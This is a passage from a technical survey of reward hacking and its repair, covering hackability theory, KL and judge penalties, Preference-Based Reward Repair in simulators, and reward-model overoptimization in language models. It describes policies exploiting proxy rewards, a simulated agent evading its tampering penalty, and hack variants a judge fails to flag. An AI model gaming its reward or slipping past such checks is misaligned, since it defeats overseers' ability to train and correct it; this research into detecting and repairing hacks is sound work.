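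The theorem also applies to a reward with a penalty subtracted, because the result is still a reward. Over the set of all policies, this corrected reward is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or values them all equally. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment.

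They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of true and proxy rewards as hackable if a dishwashing robot could solve climate change and receive no proxy reward for it, even though training a robot to wash dishes would hardly ever produce that behavior.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a weaker definition of hackability, based on the policy that developers start from. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on that base policy's behaviour. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulator, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes when cars drive as people do. A policy trained on average speed blocks the on-ramps, which keeps the highway fast but leaves the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.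 Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this definition to prove that their repaired rewards are not hackable.

### Low average error with high regret

Suppose that, of the rollouts used to fit a reward model, just under half have a true reward of 4, just under half have a true reward of 6, and 1 in 10,000 contains a hack and has a true reward of 0. The reward model gives the hack a score of 10 and scores the other rollouts correctly. Its average error is 10/10,000 = 0.001, and its scores have a correlation of 0.995 with the true reward. About 1 in 5,000 randomly chosen pairs includes the hack, so the model ranks at least 99.98% of pairs correctly.

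A policy trained to maximize this score produces the hack every time. The score is then wrong by 10 on every rollout, and the policy earns a true reward of 0 when it could have earned 6. *Regret* is the true reward lost by following a policy instead of the best one, so the regret here is 6. This example proves that low error on training data does not guarantee low regret. If the hack appeared in 1 of a million training rollouts, the average error would fall to 0.00001, but the regret would still be 6.

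A low average error on the training data does limit the damage if the policy can't move far from that data. If no rollout is more than C times as likely under the new policy as it was in the training data, the average error can grow by at most a factor of C. In the example, C is 10,000 and the average error grows from 0.001 to 10.

Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily lead to stronger language models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise finds that accuracy alone can miss overoptimization. It discusses a milder case in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, responses that score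 4 points above the mean have a true reward only 2 points above the mean, on average. Selecting high-scoring responses still raises the true reward, but by less than it raises the score. The hack is far worse because all the error is in the scores of the one kind of rollout that scores highest.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that takes the policy's movement into account. With gains measured in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy, and κ (kappa) as the correlation between the two rewards,

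gain in true reward ≥ (1/κ) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − κ²) · χ²))

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average ratio of a rollout's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, minus 1, where the average is taken over the new policy's rollouts.

For the policy that always hacks, χ² is 10,000 − 1 = 9,999. The bound guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 5.01 standard deviations, and the actual fall is 4.99. For a policy that always produces rollouts worth 6, each of those rollouts is about twice as likely as before, so χ² is about 1. The bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.90 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1.00. The reward model is therefore safe for the second policy but disastrous for the first, even though its average error is the same.

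A KL penalty also limits movement, but it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. The KL divergence of the policy that always hacks is ln(10,000), or about 9.2. The policy that maximizes reward minus a weighted KL penalty gives each rollout a probability proportional to

(probability under the reference policy) × exp(score / weight)

which produces these results in the example:

| Weight on the KL penalty | Share of hacks | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
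|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.01% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1% | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The true reward improves at first and then collapses, while the proxy reward rises throughout.

In tasks with many steps, small changes to each action can add up to a large effect while a penalty on each action stays small. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulator of diabetes patients, where the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at every step barely changes the action probabilities but moves patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore also penalized changes in how often the policy reached each combination of state and action. The median true reward was −72.6 thousand for the base policy and −599 thousand after training without a penalty. With the best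 weight for each method, the usual KL penalty on actions gave −73.4 thousand, slightly worse than the base policy, and the χ² penalty on states and actions gave −47.6 thousand. Developers who cannot observe the true reward would have to choose the weight some other way.

Another option is to train no policy and instead return the highest-scoring of N responses from the starting model. The chance that the hack is among them is 1% with N = 100 and 63% with N = 10,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that low regret with this kind of selection also requires coverage, which loosely means that the starting model must give good responses enough probability.

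*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a rule for stopping training early. It treats reward functions as vectors and assumes that the angle between the proxy reward used in training and the true reward is below a known limit. Training stops as soon as continuing would lower any reward within that angle of the proxy. This prevents a fall in the true reward, but it can end training while the true reward is still rising. The paper suggests that developers could use the same theorems to tell when they need more information about the true reward, and then refine their estimate of it.

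### What one refit repairs

Before the policy in the example exploits the hack, a sample of 500 labelled rollouts has a 95% chance of containing no hacks. After the policy has learned to hack every time, every rollout in such a sample contains one. People label these rollouts as worth 0, the refit lowers the hack's score, and retraining on the new reward leads to rollouts worth 6. Any score below 6 removes the incentive to hack, so the refit does not have to get the hack's value exactly right.

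But the new records contain only that hack. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 9 to a second, unrelated hack that is worth 1. The policy never produced it in the first round, because the first hack scored higher, so none of the new labels cover it. After the refit it has the highest score, and the next policy produces it every time, with a regret of 5. If the reward model overrates many unrelated hacks, the loop may need a separate round for each, and users receive the bad behaviour in every round. A refit that generalizes from one hack to similar ones needs fewer rounds.

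The new records also contain no honest rollouts. Developers who refit on them alone could lose the distinction between rollouts worth 4 and rollouts worth 6, so they need to keep the old labels.

Training less aggressively makes the hack easier to repair. With a KL weight of 1, about 5 of 500 labelled rollouts would contain the hack, which is enough to notice it. Users would meanwhile receive an average true reward of 5.7, more than they had before training.

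### When a penalty removes the incentive to hack

Developers can also leave the reward alone and subtract a penalty whenever a judge flags a hack. A simplified calculation, which is not a published theorem, shows how good the judge has to be. Suppose a hack gains Δ more reward than the best honest behaviour. The judge flags the hack with probability p and honest behaviour with probability q, and each flag costs λ. The hack then loses λp on average and honest behaviour loses λq, so the hack's remaining advantage is

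Δ − λ(p − q)

The penalty deters a hack when λ(p − q) is greater than Δ, the hack's gain. With λ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, λ(p − q) is 0.4, so the penalty doesn't deter hacks that gain more than 0.4. The hack in the earlier example gains 10 − 6 = 4, so the same judge would deter it only with λ above 5.

Developers estimate p from hacks they have already seen. The next table shows what happens to a hack worth 0.3 as the policy finds variants that the judge recognizes less often, while q stays at 0.1.

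| p for the variant | Advantage of hacking at λ = 0.5 | λ needed to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.10 | above 0.375 |
| 0.6 | +0.05 | above 0.6 |
| 0.2 | +0.25 | above 3 |
| 0.1 | +0.30 | no value works |
| 0 | +0.35 | no value works |

In the last row, the penalty increases the advantage of hacking over honest behaviour, because the judge sometimes flags honest behaviour but never flags the new variant of the hack.

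The average p can be high even when such a variant exists. Suppose a hack has ten equally common variants, and the judge always recognizes nine and never recognizes the tenth. The judge's measured p is 0.9, but training moves the policy towards the tenth variant, where p = 0. The condition therefore has to hold separately for every variant that the policy can find. It failed for the simulated REALab agent, which learned to evade its tampering penalty. Other researchers have tested learned penalties in language model training.

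A larger λ magnifies the effect of false alarms, which do harm when the judge flags some kinds of honest behaviour more often than others. If the judge flags all honest behaviour at the same rate, honest rollouts all lose the same amount on average, so their ranking does not change. But suppose it flags 30% of honest medical answers and 5% of other honest answers. With λ = 3, honest medical answers lose 0.75 more reward on average than other honest answers, and training pushes the policy away from giving them.

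The difference p − q also appears in research on noisy graders, where it is called Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models reinforcement learning with a grader that passes or fails each answer and sometimes makes mistakes. Training favours correct answers if the index is positive, meaning that the grader passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, and favours wrong answers if it is negative. The model has no other reward competing with the grader, which corresponds to Δ = 0 in the calculation above. When a hack also earns reward elsewhere, p − q has to exceed Δ/λ rather than just zero.

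*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction for positive indexes by training three families of models with software tests that wrongly accept some programs. As the theory predicts, the share of reward going to wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any family. But in one run where the average looked harmless, close to half of that reward went to programs with real bugs, and the buggy programs were concentrated on tasks the researchers could predict in advance.

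### Low-stakes alignment

Refitting after the fact allows some harm in each round. Paul Christiano's post *low stakes alignment* describes when that is tolerable. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain.

His formal version considers T decisions in sequence. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at decision t and an aligned system makes every later decision. Let ρ be the largest difference that one output can make to this utility, and let k be the number of decisions that pass before training on new data takes effect. The goal is a total loss, compared with an aligned system, of order

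ρ · k · √T

The average loss per decision is then of order ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system stays in use. Ignoring constant factors, with k = 1,000 it is 0.1ρ after 100 million decisions and 0.01ρ after 10 billion. The goal is of little use if ρk, the most damage the system can do before retraining, is close to the total value at stake. For example, a chatbot fault that might do little harm in one answer may do a great deal if it recurs in a million conversations before retraining.

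Christiano argues that continued training reaches this goal if the objective is right. He imagines an aligned system making all T decisions, then replaces its outputs with the real system's outputs one at a time. The total loss is the sum of the changes caused by these replacements, so keeping the average loss per decision low is enough. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by many small corrections, has a standard guarantee here. If the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips to get stuck in), the total loss grows only in proportion to √T, even when the inputs change over time. The system does badly for a while after each change and then adapts.

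Neural networks do not have convex loss functions, but Christiano expects a similar bound if developers compare the system with the best model that training could find. He calls this argument heuristic. He also assumes in the proof that developers can compute U_t exactly, and acknowledges that in reality they can't, because some consequences take years to appear. He chose the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, so the argument gives no reason to think that users' ratings are a good one.

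Low stakes also require that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people. Christiano warns that even then, a situation can deteriorate through many small steps that people don't understand.

### Irreversible errors and asking for help

Averages aren't useful when one mistake can end the whole run. A system that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that sees an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes how dangerous an action was. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

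The first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means the agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others. If the agent takes a million steps across 10,000 sections and can ask 1,000 questions, it gets no answer in at least 9,000 sections. It therefore has to guess on about 900,000 steps, and about 450,000 of those guesses are wrong. With the paper's safety-variation constant set to 1, a wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 0.000025, so the agent has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

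Plaut and colleagues then add assumptions under which the agent succeeds. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and this class must be simple enough to learn in ordinary settings without catastrophes. The second assumption is *local generalization*, which limits the risk of using advice from one situation in a similar one. If x and x′ are two inputs, then taking the mentor's action for x′ when facing x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

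L · (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L.

The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action. It follows its prediction if the mentor gave that same answer to an earlier question about a close enough input, and otherwise it asks for help. Learning limits how many mistakes the algorithm makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. As the number of steps grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help fall to zero.

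The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may learn to be equally careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application if nobody can provide a mentor for it who is almost always safe. They also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, which rules out the agent changing what the mentor recommends.

A useful agent must do more than avoid catastrophe, since it could often do that by doing nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward. It illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying actions cannot tell which is which before choosing. Most earlier proofs avoid the problem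 by assuming that every error is recoverable or that the agent starts with enough knowledge to stay safe.

The proof splits the agent's regret into two parts. One comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the situations the agent reaches, and the other comes from reaching worse situations. An agent that reliably avoids catastrophe, in the sense described earlier, keeps both parts small. Its average reward per step therefore approaches the mentor's, while it asks for help less and less often.

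The approach to self-sufficiency can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions after T steps grows in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

For a million steps, ignoring constant factors, this allows questions on about 3% of steps when n = 1, 53% when n = 10 and 93% when n = 100. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Starting with existing data could reduce the number of questions considerably, but the algorithm also needs a detector that perfectly measures how familiar each situation is, and nobody has one.

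## Experiments in simulators: repairing a reward from human comparisons

The experiments in this section imitate the deployment loop in simulators, where a program with access to the true reward provides most labels.

### Labels collected before or during training

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games. They fitted a reward model to labels, each a choice between two clips one to two seconds long, and kept collecting labels while the policy trained. They also ran a version that collected all its labels at the start of training. Both versions used 700 labels for each robot task and, with minor exceptions, 5,500 for each Atari game. In both, a program chose the clip with the higher true reward, so the labels differed in timing but not in number or accuracy.

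The version with only early labels performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the policy moving on to situations that the early clips did not show, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. But early clips also show unskilled play, and this version may have performed poorly simply because such play makes poor training data.

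A later experiment makes that explanation less likely. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with 6,800 labels each, 6,300 of them collected during training. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This reward model had already learned from competent play, so it should have made the new agent's task easier.

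The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained alongside a changing reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, because they found ways to raise the predicted reward while the game score fell sharply. Agents that received new labels throughout training sometimes exploited the reward model too, especially when the labels were noisy, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. They suggest that continued labeling stops an exploit because people can mark it as bad once it becomes common in the agent's play.

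A reward model that works well while it trains alongside one policy can therefore fail when developers reuse it to train another. This matters for deployment because developers may want to train a later system with an existing reward model.

Both of these projects learned the whole reward from labels, and later experiments with language models also retrained the whole reward model each round. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' *Preference-Based Reward Repair* (PBRR), first published in October 2025 and later revised, instead keeps a proxy reward that a person has written and learns only a correction to it.

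### How Preference-Based Reward Repair works

The repaired reward is

r̂ = r_proxy + g

where g is a neural network that assigns a correction to each step of a run. A negative correction acts as a learned penalty. The method also needs a reference policy, which could be a set of simple rules or a policy already in use. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward. In the first round g is zero, so this is simply the written proxy.
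2. Record k runs of this policy and k runs of the reference policy.
3. Ask which run is better in each of the k² pairs that contain one run from each policy.
4. Fit a new g to all the comparisons from this round and earlier ones.

The comparisons alone do not determine g, because developers can fix a wrong ranking by raising one score or by lowering the other. The loss function therefore has three terms:

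loss = preference loss + λ₁ · L⁺ + λ₂ · L⁻

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss applied to the repaired scores. L⁺ is the average of g² for both runs in the pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly, so it discourages changes to scores that already seem right. L⁻ is the average of g² for only the preferred run in the pairs that the original proxy ranked wrongly, so it doesn't penalize lowering the other run's score.

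Suppose the proxy gives one run a score of 8 and another a score of 5, and a person prefers the second. The proxy implies only a 5% chance of that choice, for a preference loss of 3.05. Three possible repairs put the second run 1 point ahead:

| Correction to the first run | Correction to the second run | Repaired scores | Preference loss | L⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 4 and 5 | 0.31 | 0 |
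| −2 | +2 | 6 and 7 | 0.31 | 4 |
| 0 | +4 | 8 and 9 | 0.31 | 16 |

The preference loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so it is the same for all three. L⁻ favours lowering the first run to 4 and leaving the second at 5.

This choice affects what the next policy tries. Suppose a third kind of run, which neither policy has produced yet, has a proxy score of 7. If the repair lowers the first run to 4, the third kind now has the highest score, so the next policy produces it and people can judge it. If the repair raises the second run to 9, the next policy copies the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed the loss for optimistic proxies, which overvalue bad behaviour more often than they undervalue good behaviour. With such a proxy, the method can lower the scores of overvalued behaviours one at a time until the policy reaches a good behaviour.

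### Results in four simulators

The researchers tested the method on four tasks in which training on the written proxy leads to reward hacking.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | Gives reward at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Trained to water only a few of the tomatoes | 361 |
| Merging traffic onto a highway | Rewards average speed, so cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few demonstrations by a model of human drivers | 361 |
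| Giving insulin to a diabetes patient | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of health | Imitates a few demonstrations by a hand-tuned controller | 1,521 |
| Setting pandemic lockdowns | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Imitates real governments' strategies | 6,241 |

They compared PBRR with five other methods. One trains on the unrepaired proxy with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. Two learn a whole reward from comparisons, one with such a penalty and one without. The last two learn an additive correction, again with and without the penalty, but use only the ordinary preference loss. To make the penalties as effective as possible, the researchers chose their type and weight using the true reward, which PBRR did not use for this purpose.

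Scores are the true reward, scaled so that the reference policy gets 0 and a policy trained directly on the true reward gets 1. After two rounds, PBRR scored well above every other method on three tasks, and on the traffic task it matched the method that learns a whole reward from comparisons without a penalty. By the end, it matched or beat every other method and outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks. It was also more stable on every task except insulin. Other methods sometimes got worse after receiving more labels, which would be hard to notice without access to the true reward.

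These results originally came from three runs per method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six more and averaged the middle five of the nine scores. PBRR was significantly better than each other method in at least one round on every task except traffic, and no other method was significantly better than PBRR after labelling began. Requiring a significant lead in only one round is a fairly weak test because each task has several rounds. The extra runs stopped earlier than the original runs on three of the tasks.

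PBRR needs fewer labels than the other methods, but still needs many. Two rounds take 722 comparisons for tomatoes or traffic, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for lockdowns. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short clips. At five seconds each, the 12,482 lockdown comparisons would take about 17 hours, and they would probably take longer because each one covers two whole runs of 192 steps. A person might save time by ranking the 158 runs in a round instead of judging all 6,241 pairs, but the researchers did not test this.

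The researchers also ran a version of Ibarz and colleagues' test by freezing the repaired reward and training new policies on it. In the traffic, insulin and lockdown tasks, the new policies came close to the best achievable score. Training them for longer than the policies in the repair rounds did no harm in the traffic and lockdown tasks, but performance eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used during the repair. Stopping there keeps the new policy close to behaviour that the comparisons covered, but it also means that a repaired reward may not be safe for a developer who has more computing power for training.

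### Where the improvement comes from

PBRR differs from the other methods in both its loss and its choice of comparisons, so the researchers changed one at a time. Replacing the three-term loss with the ordinary preference loss lowered the average true reward and made training less stable on every task. Giving the three-term loss to the other correction methods made them as efficient as PBRR only on the traffic task, so the choice of comparisons also matters on the other tasks. Removing just L⁺ or just L⁻ hurt performance only on the lockdown and insulin tasks, with L⁺ mattering more for lockdowns and L⁻ for insulin.

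The tomato grid is simple enough to show how the ordinary preference loss fails. The reference policy's runs usually win the early comparisons, so the fit raises the scores of the few tomatoes the reference policy waters. The next policy goes to those tomatoes and never explores the rest of the grid.

A correction method that compares only the current policy's own runs has a different problem. At first, all its runs head for the sprinkler. Some water more tomatoes on the way than others, so they win the comparisons, and the correction raises the scores of the tomatoes along that route. More labels do not help while all the runs share this fault, because the policy keeps following the route and the researchers never get labels for the rest of the grid.

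Learning a whole reward from comparisons produced a different error. After 1,800 comparisons, in which the run that visited more tomatoes always won, the reward model gave credit for every visit to a tomato, whereas the true reward counts only the first visit to each one. The next policy therefore stayed at a single tomato and collected the same reward repeatedly, much like the boat that circled in the lagoon.

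Comparing the current policy with a different one avoids this narrowness but has a drawback. When half of each round's comparisons were instead between runs from the current policy, PBRR did worse in the early rounds on tomatoes and lockdowns, and in later rounds on insulin. On lockdowns, however, this version eventually did better than the standard one. Comparisons with the reference policy may be most useful for removing gross errors, after which comparisons within the current policy may help to refine it.

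### The regret bound

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that a variant of PBRR learns at a guaranteed rate in a much simpler setting. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the true reward of a run is a weighted sum of d known features. People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. In each round the method runs two policies, and its regret is the best policy's true reward minus the average true reward of those two.

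The variant keeps a set of policies that could still be optimal given the labels so far. It compares the current policy with the reference policy only if both are in this set and the comparison would be informative enough. Otherwise, it compares the two policies in the set whose difference in features is most uncertain. A larger value of the constant C₁, which is at least 1, lets the variant use the reference policy more often.

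If the researchers know how the environment responds to actions, and they use the smallest regularization constant that the theorem allows, the total regret after T rounds is, with high probability, at most of order

C₁ · (W√(κB) + √d + BW√d) · √(Td)

ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. B limits the size of a run's features, W limits the size of their weights, and κ (kappa) is large when some comparisons are almost certain to go one way. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero. A second theorem gives a bound that also grows with √T when the environment's responses are unknown. Up to constants, both bounds match those of an earlier method that learns rewards from comparisons without a written proxy. The theorems show that starting from a proxy and a reference policy need not slow learning down much, but they do not show that it speeds learning up.

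The constant κ grows roughly exponentially with B times W, from about 405 when BW is 6 to about 485 million when BW is 20. The researchers checked the theorem on three random environments with 6 states, 3 actions and runs of 4 steps, using 50,000 rounds. Regret grew more slowly than √T over the second half of the rounds, which is consistent with the theorem. But they had to make the method rule out policies far more readily than the theorem permits, because otherwise it would not have ruled out any within a feasible number of rounds.

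The theorem also does not cover the version of PBRR tested on the four tasks. That version sets C₁ to 0 and always compares the current policy with the reference policy, because nobody can compute the set of possibly optimal policies when the reward is a large neural network.

For this simpler version, they prove only that the repaired policy eventually does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes unlimited, error-free labels that cover every run either policy can produce, and a repaired reward that agrees with all of them. Once the policy stops changing between rounds, people have compared all its runs with all the reference policy's runs. Because the policy is optimal for the repaired reward, that reward ranks its runs at least as high as the reference policy's, and the labels confirm this ranking. The true and repaired rewards are then unhackable in the sense of Skalse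 and colleagues, but only for these two policies. The result does not rule out a much better policy that the repaired reward undervalues.

### Simulated labels

The PBRR experiments used only simulated labels, which contained random errors, though rarely when one run was much better than the other. The tomato grid experiments also tested noisier labels. A small increase in noise had no effect, but doubling the noise parameter, which would lower the accuracy of a comparison from 90% to 75%, for example, made the results worse.

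Random noise is easier to handle than a mistake that people make consistently. In the tomato task, for example, the sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered. The simulated labeller's choices are based on which tomatoes really have water, but a person who judged by appearance would prefer the sprinkler runs and so agree with the faulty proxy. L⁺ would then preserve the proxy's error, because it discourages corrections wherever the labels and the proxy agree.

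The earlier experiments did include human labels, with mixed results. Christiano and colleagues found that on most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. On one robot task, human labels worked better, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright. Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels did better than simulated ones on one game and clearly worse on three. People had tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to head in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

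The usual model also assumes that people compare clips by adding up the reward in each, but they may not. Suppose two clips contain no reward, but one shows a robot walking towards its goal and the other shows it walking towards a cliff. The model predicts an even split, but most people would prefer the first. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) found the usual assumption flawed. Their alternative, in which people prefer the clip with less regret, predicts human choices better. According to *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, ignoring a labeller's irrationality or bias could also lead to poor estimates of what they prefer.

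Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing whole runs on three of the tasks and long segments on the insulin task. A whole run's total reward includes what happens after the robot reaches the cliff. But one label then covers hundreds of steps, and fitting involves inferring which of them made the run worse. Another approach is to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests with human participants whether researchers can lead people to express preferences that fit a chosen model more closely.

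### The reference policy and undervalued behaviour

The results were largely unchanged when the researchers replaced the reference policy with a randomly initialized one. They conclude that a reference policy helps by covering situations that the current policy does not, and that it doesn't have to perform well. A random policy can't hurt anyone in a simulator, but developers of an insulin pump could not give patients random doses to get a comparison. They would need a safe reference policy or a good simulator. They would also need a way to observe the hacking policy without exposing patients to it, because the first round records runs of a policy trained on the faulty proxy.

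The loss favours lowering scores, which could make PBRR fail when the proxy undervalues good behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this bias fades as labels accumulate. They set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 10 divided by the number of comparisons that the original proxy ranks correctly, so each weight is 0.1 with 100 such comparisons and 0.005 with 2,000. By then the ordinary preference loss dominates, and it can raise a score as easily as lower one.

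The experiments partly support this answer. The written proxy for insulin already undervalues good treatment because good treatment costs money, and PBRR still did best on that task. The researchers also built three more proxies that undervalue good behaviour:

- In the tomato grid, the proxy penalized visits to some of the tomatoes. PBRR came close to the best achievable score but needed more comparisons than before.
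- For lockdowns, the proxy cut the penalty for critical cases to a twentieth of its true size, which undervalued policies that prevented such cases. PBRR still needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.
- For traffic, the proxy left out the reward for speed. One round of comparisons was enough to repair it.

PBRR failed in the tomato grid when the researchers replaced the proxy with a random neural network. They suggest learning the whole reward from comparisons when the proxy contains nothing useful.

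Fading regularization also does not provide labels for behaviour that nobody has compared. In the earlier example, the first repair left scores of 4 and 5 for the two runs and 7 for the third kind of run. Suppose the third kind is better than the reference policy's run, and a fourth kind is better still but has a proxy score of only 3. The next policy produces the third kind, people prefer it to the reference policy's run, and the repaired reward already agrees. No comparison includes the fourth kind, so there is no evidence for raising its score, even if λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example. The variant in their regret theorem would eventually explore the fourth kind, but it depends on the set of possibly optimal policies, which they could not compute for the four tasks.

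## Experiments with language models: retraining the reward model each round

Experiments on overoptimization in language models often rely on a gold reward model, because nobody can write the true reward for an open-ended answer as code and collecting enough human judgements to track a policy throughout training is expensive.

### The gold reward model method

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the true reward. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized a policy using only a proxy's scores and recorded the policy's gold score.

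The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold score R well, one for returning the best of n responses and one for reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the gains. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it also held for values up to 60,000.

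Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size ranked responses little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy overoptimized about as much as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, though the researchers tried only these two sizes. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, but the pattern also occurs in other models. In his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert says that it recurs in training runs, with the training reward continuing to rise while other evaluations peak and then decline.

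The method measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. Gao and colleagues point out that it does not measure the gap between the labels and what people want. A gold model can be wrong in the same way as the people who judged the hovering robot hand, but the experiment would still treat its scores as correct. The gold model also stays fixed, whereas a product's users may want different things after months of using it.

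### A prediction for repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict what would happen if developers refitted the reward model at intervals. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is k times the gain from a round of length d/k:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

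Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, and refitting the reward model for each, adds βd log k to the gold score. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, a single round of distance 7.4 brings the gold score back to zero, while four rounds covering the same distance raise it to 5.1. If each round stopped at its own peak, every round would add the same amount.

Gao and colleagues expected this to break down beyond some number of rounds and left the assumptions for others to test. Ordinary noise in the proxy lowers α, and the formula also predicts that refitting can't recover the part of the reward lost to this noise.

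### Four rounds with simulated labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the cycle for four rounds. Each round has the same steps:

1. Sample two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from the latest policy.
2. Have the gold model choose the better response in each pair.
3. Fit a new reward model, always starting from the same base model.
4. Train a policy on the resulting reward for 6,000 steps.

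The procedure leaves three choices open, and the researchers compared several options for each.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons used to fit the reward model | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds that keeps the total constant |
| Reward used to train the policy | Latest reward model; average score of all reward models so far; lowest of their scores; a single model with their averaged parameters |
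| Starting point for the policy | Original policy; last round's final policy; a point between last round's starting and final parameters |

The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. The gold model had 7 billion and came from AlpacaFarm, a published framework for simulating human feedback. Most results average eight runs with different random seeds, but the configuration that restarted from the original policy and used only the latest comparisons and reward model had four seeds.

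The KL penalty was very weak, with a weight of 0.0001, so a policy with a KL divergence of 200 lost only 0.02 points of reward. This let the researchers observe severe overoptimization, but the policies also moved further than they would have under a stronger penalty or with early stopping.

### Keeping the old comparisons

In the first round, the average gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences under all three ways of choosing comparisons, as long as the policy restarted from the original each time.

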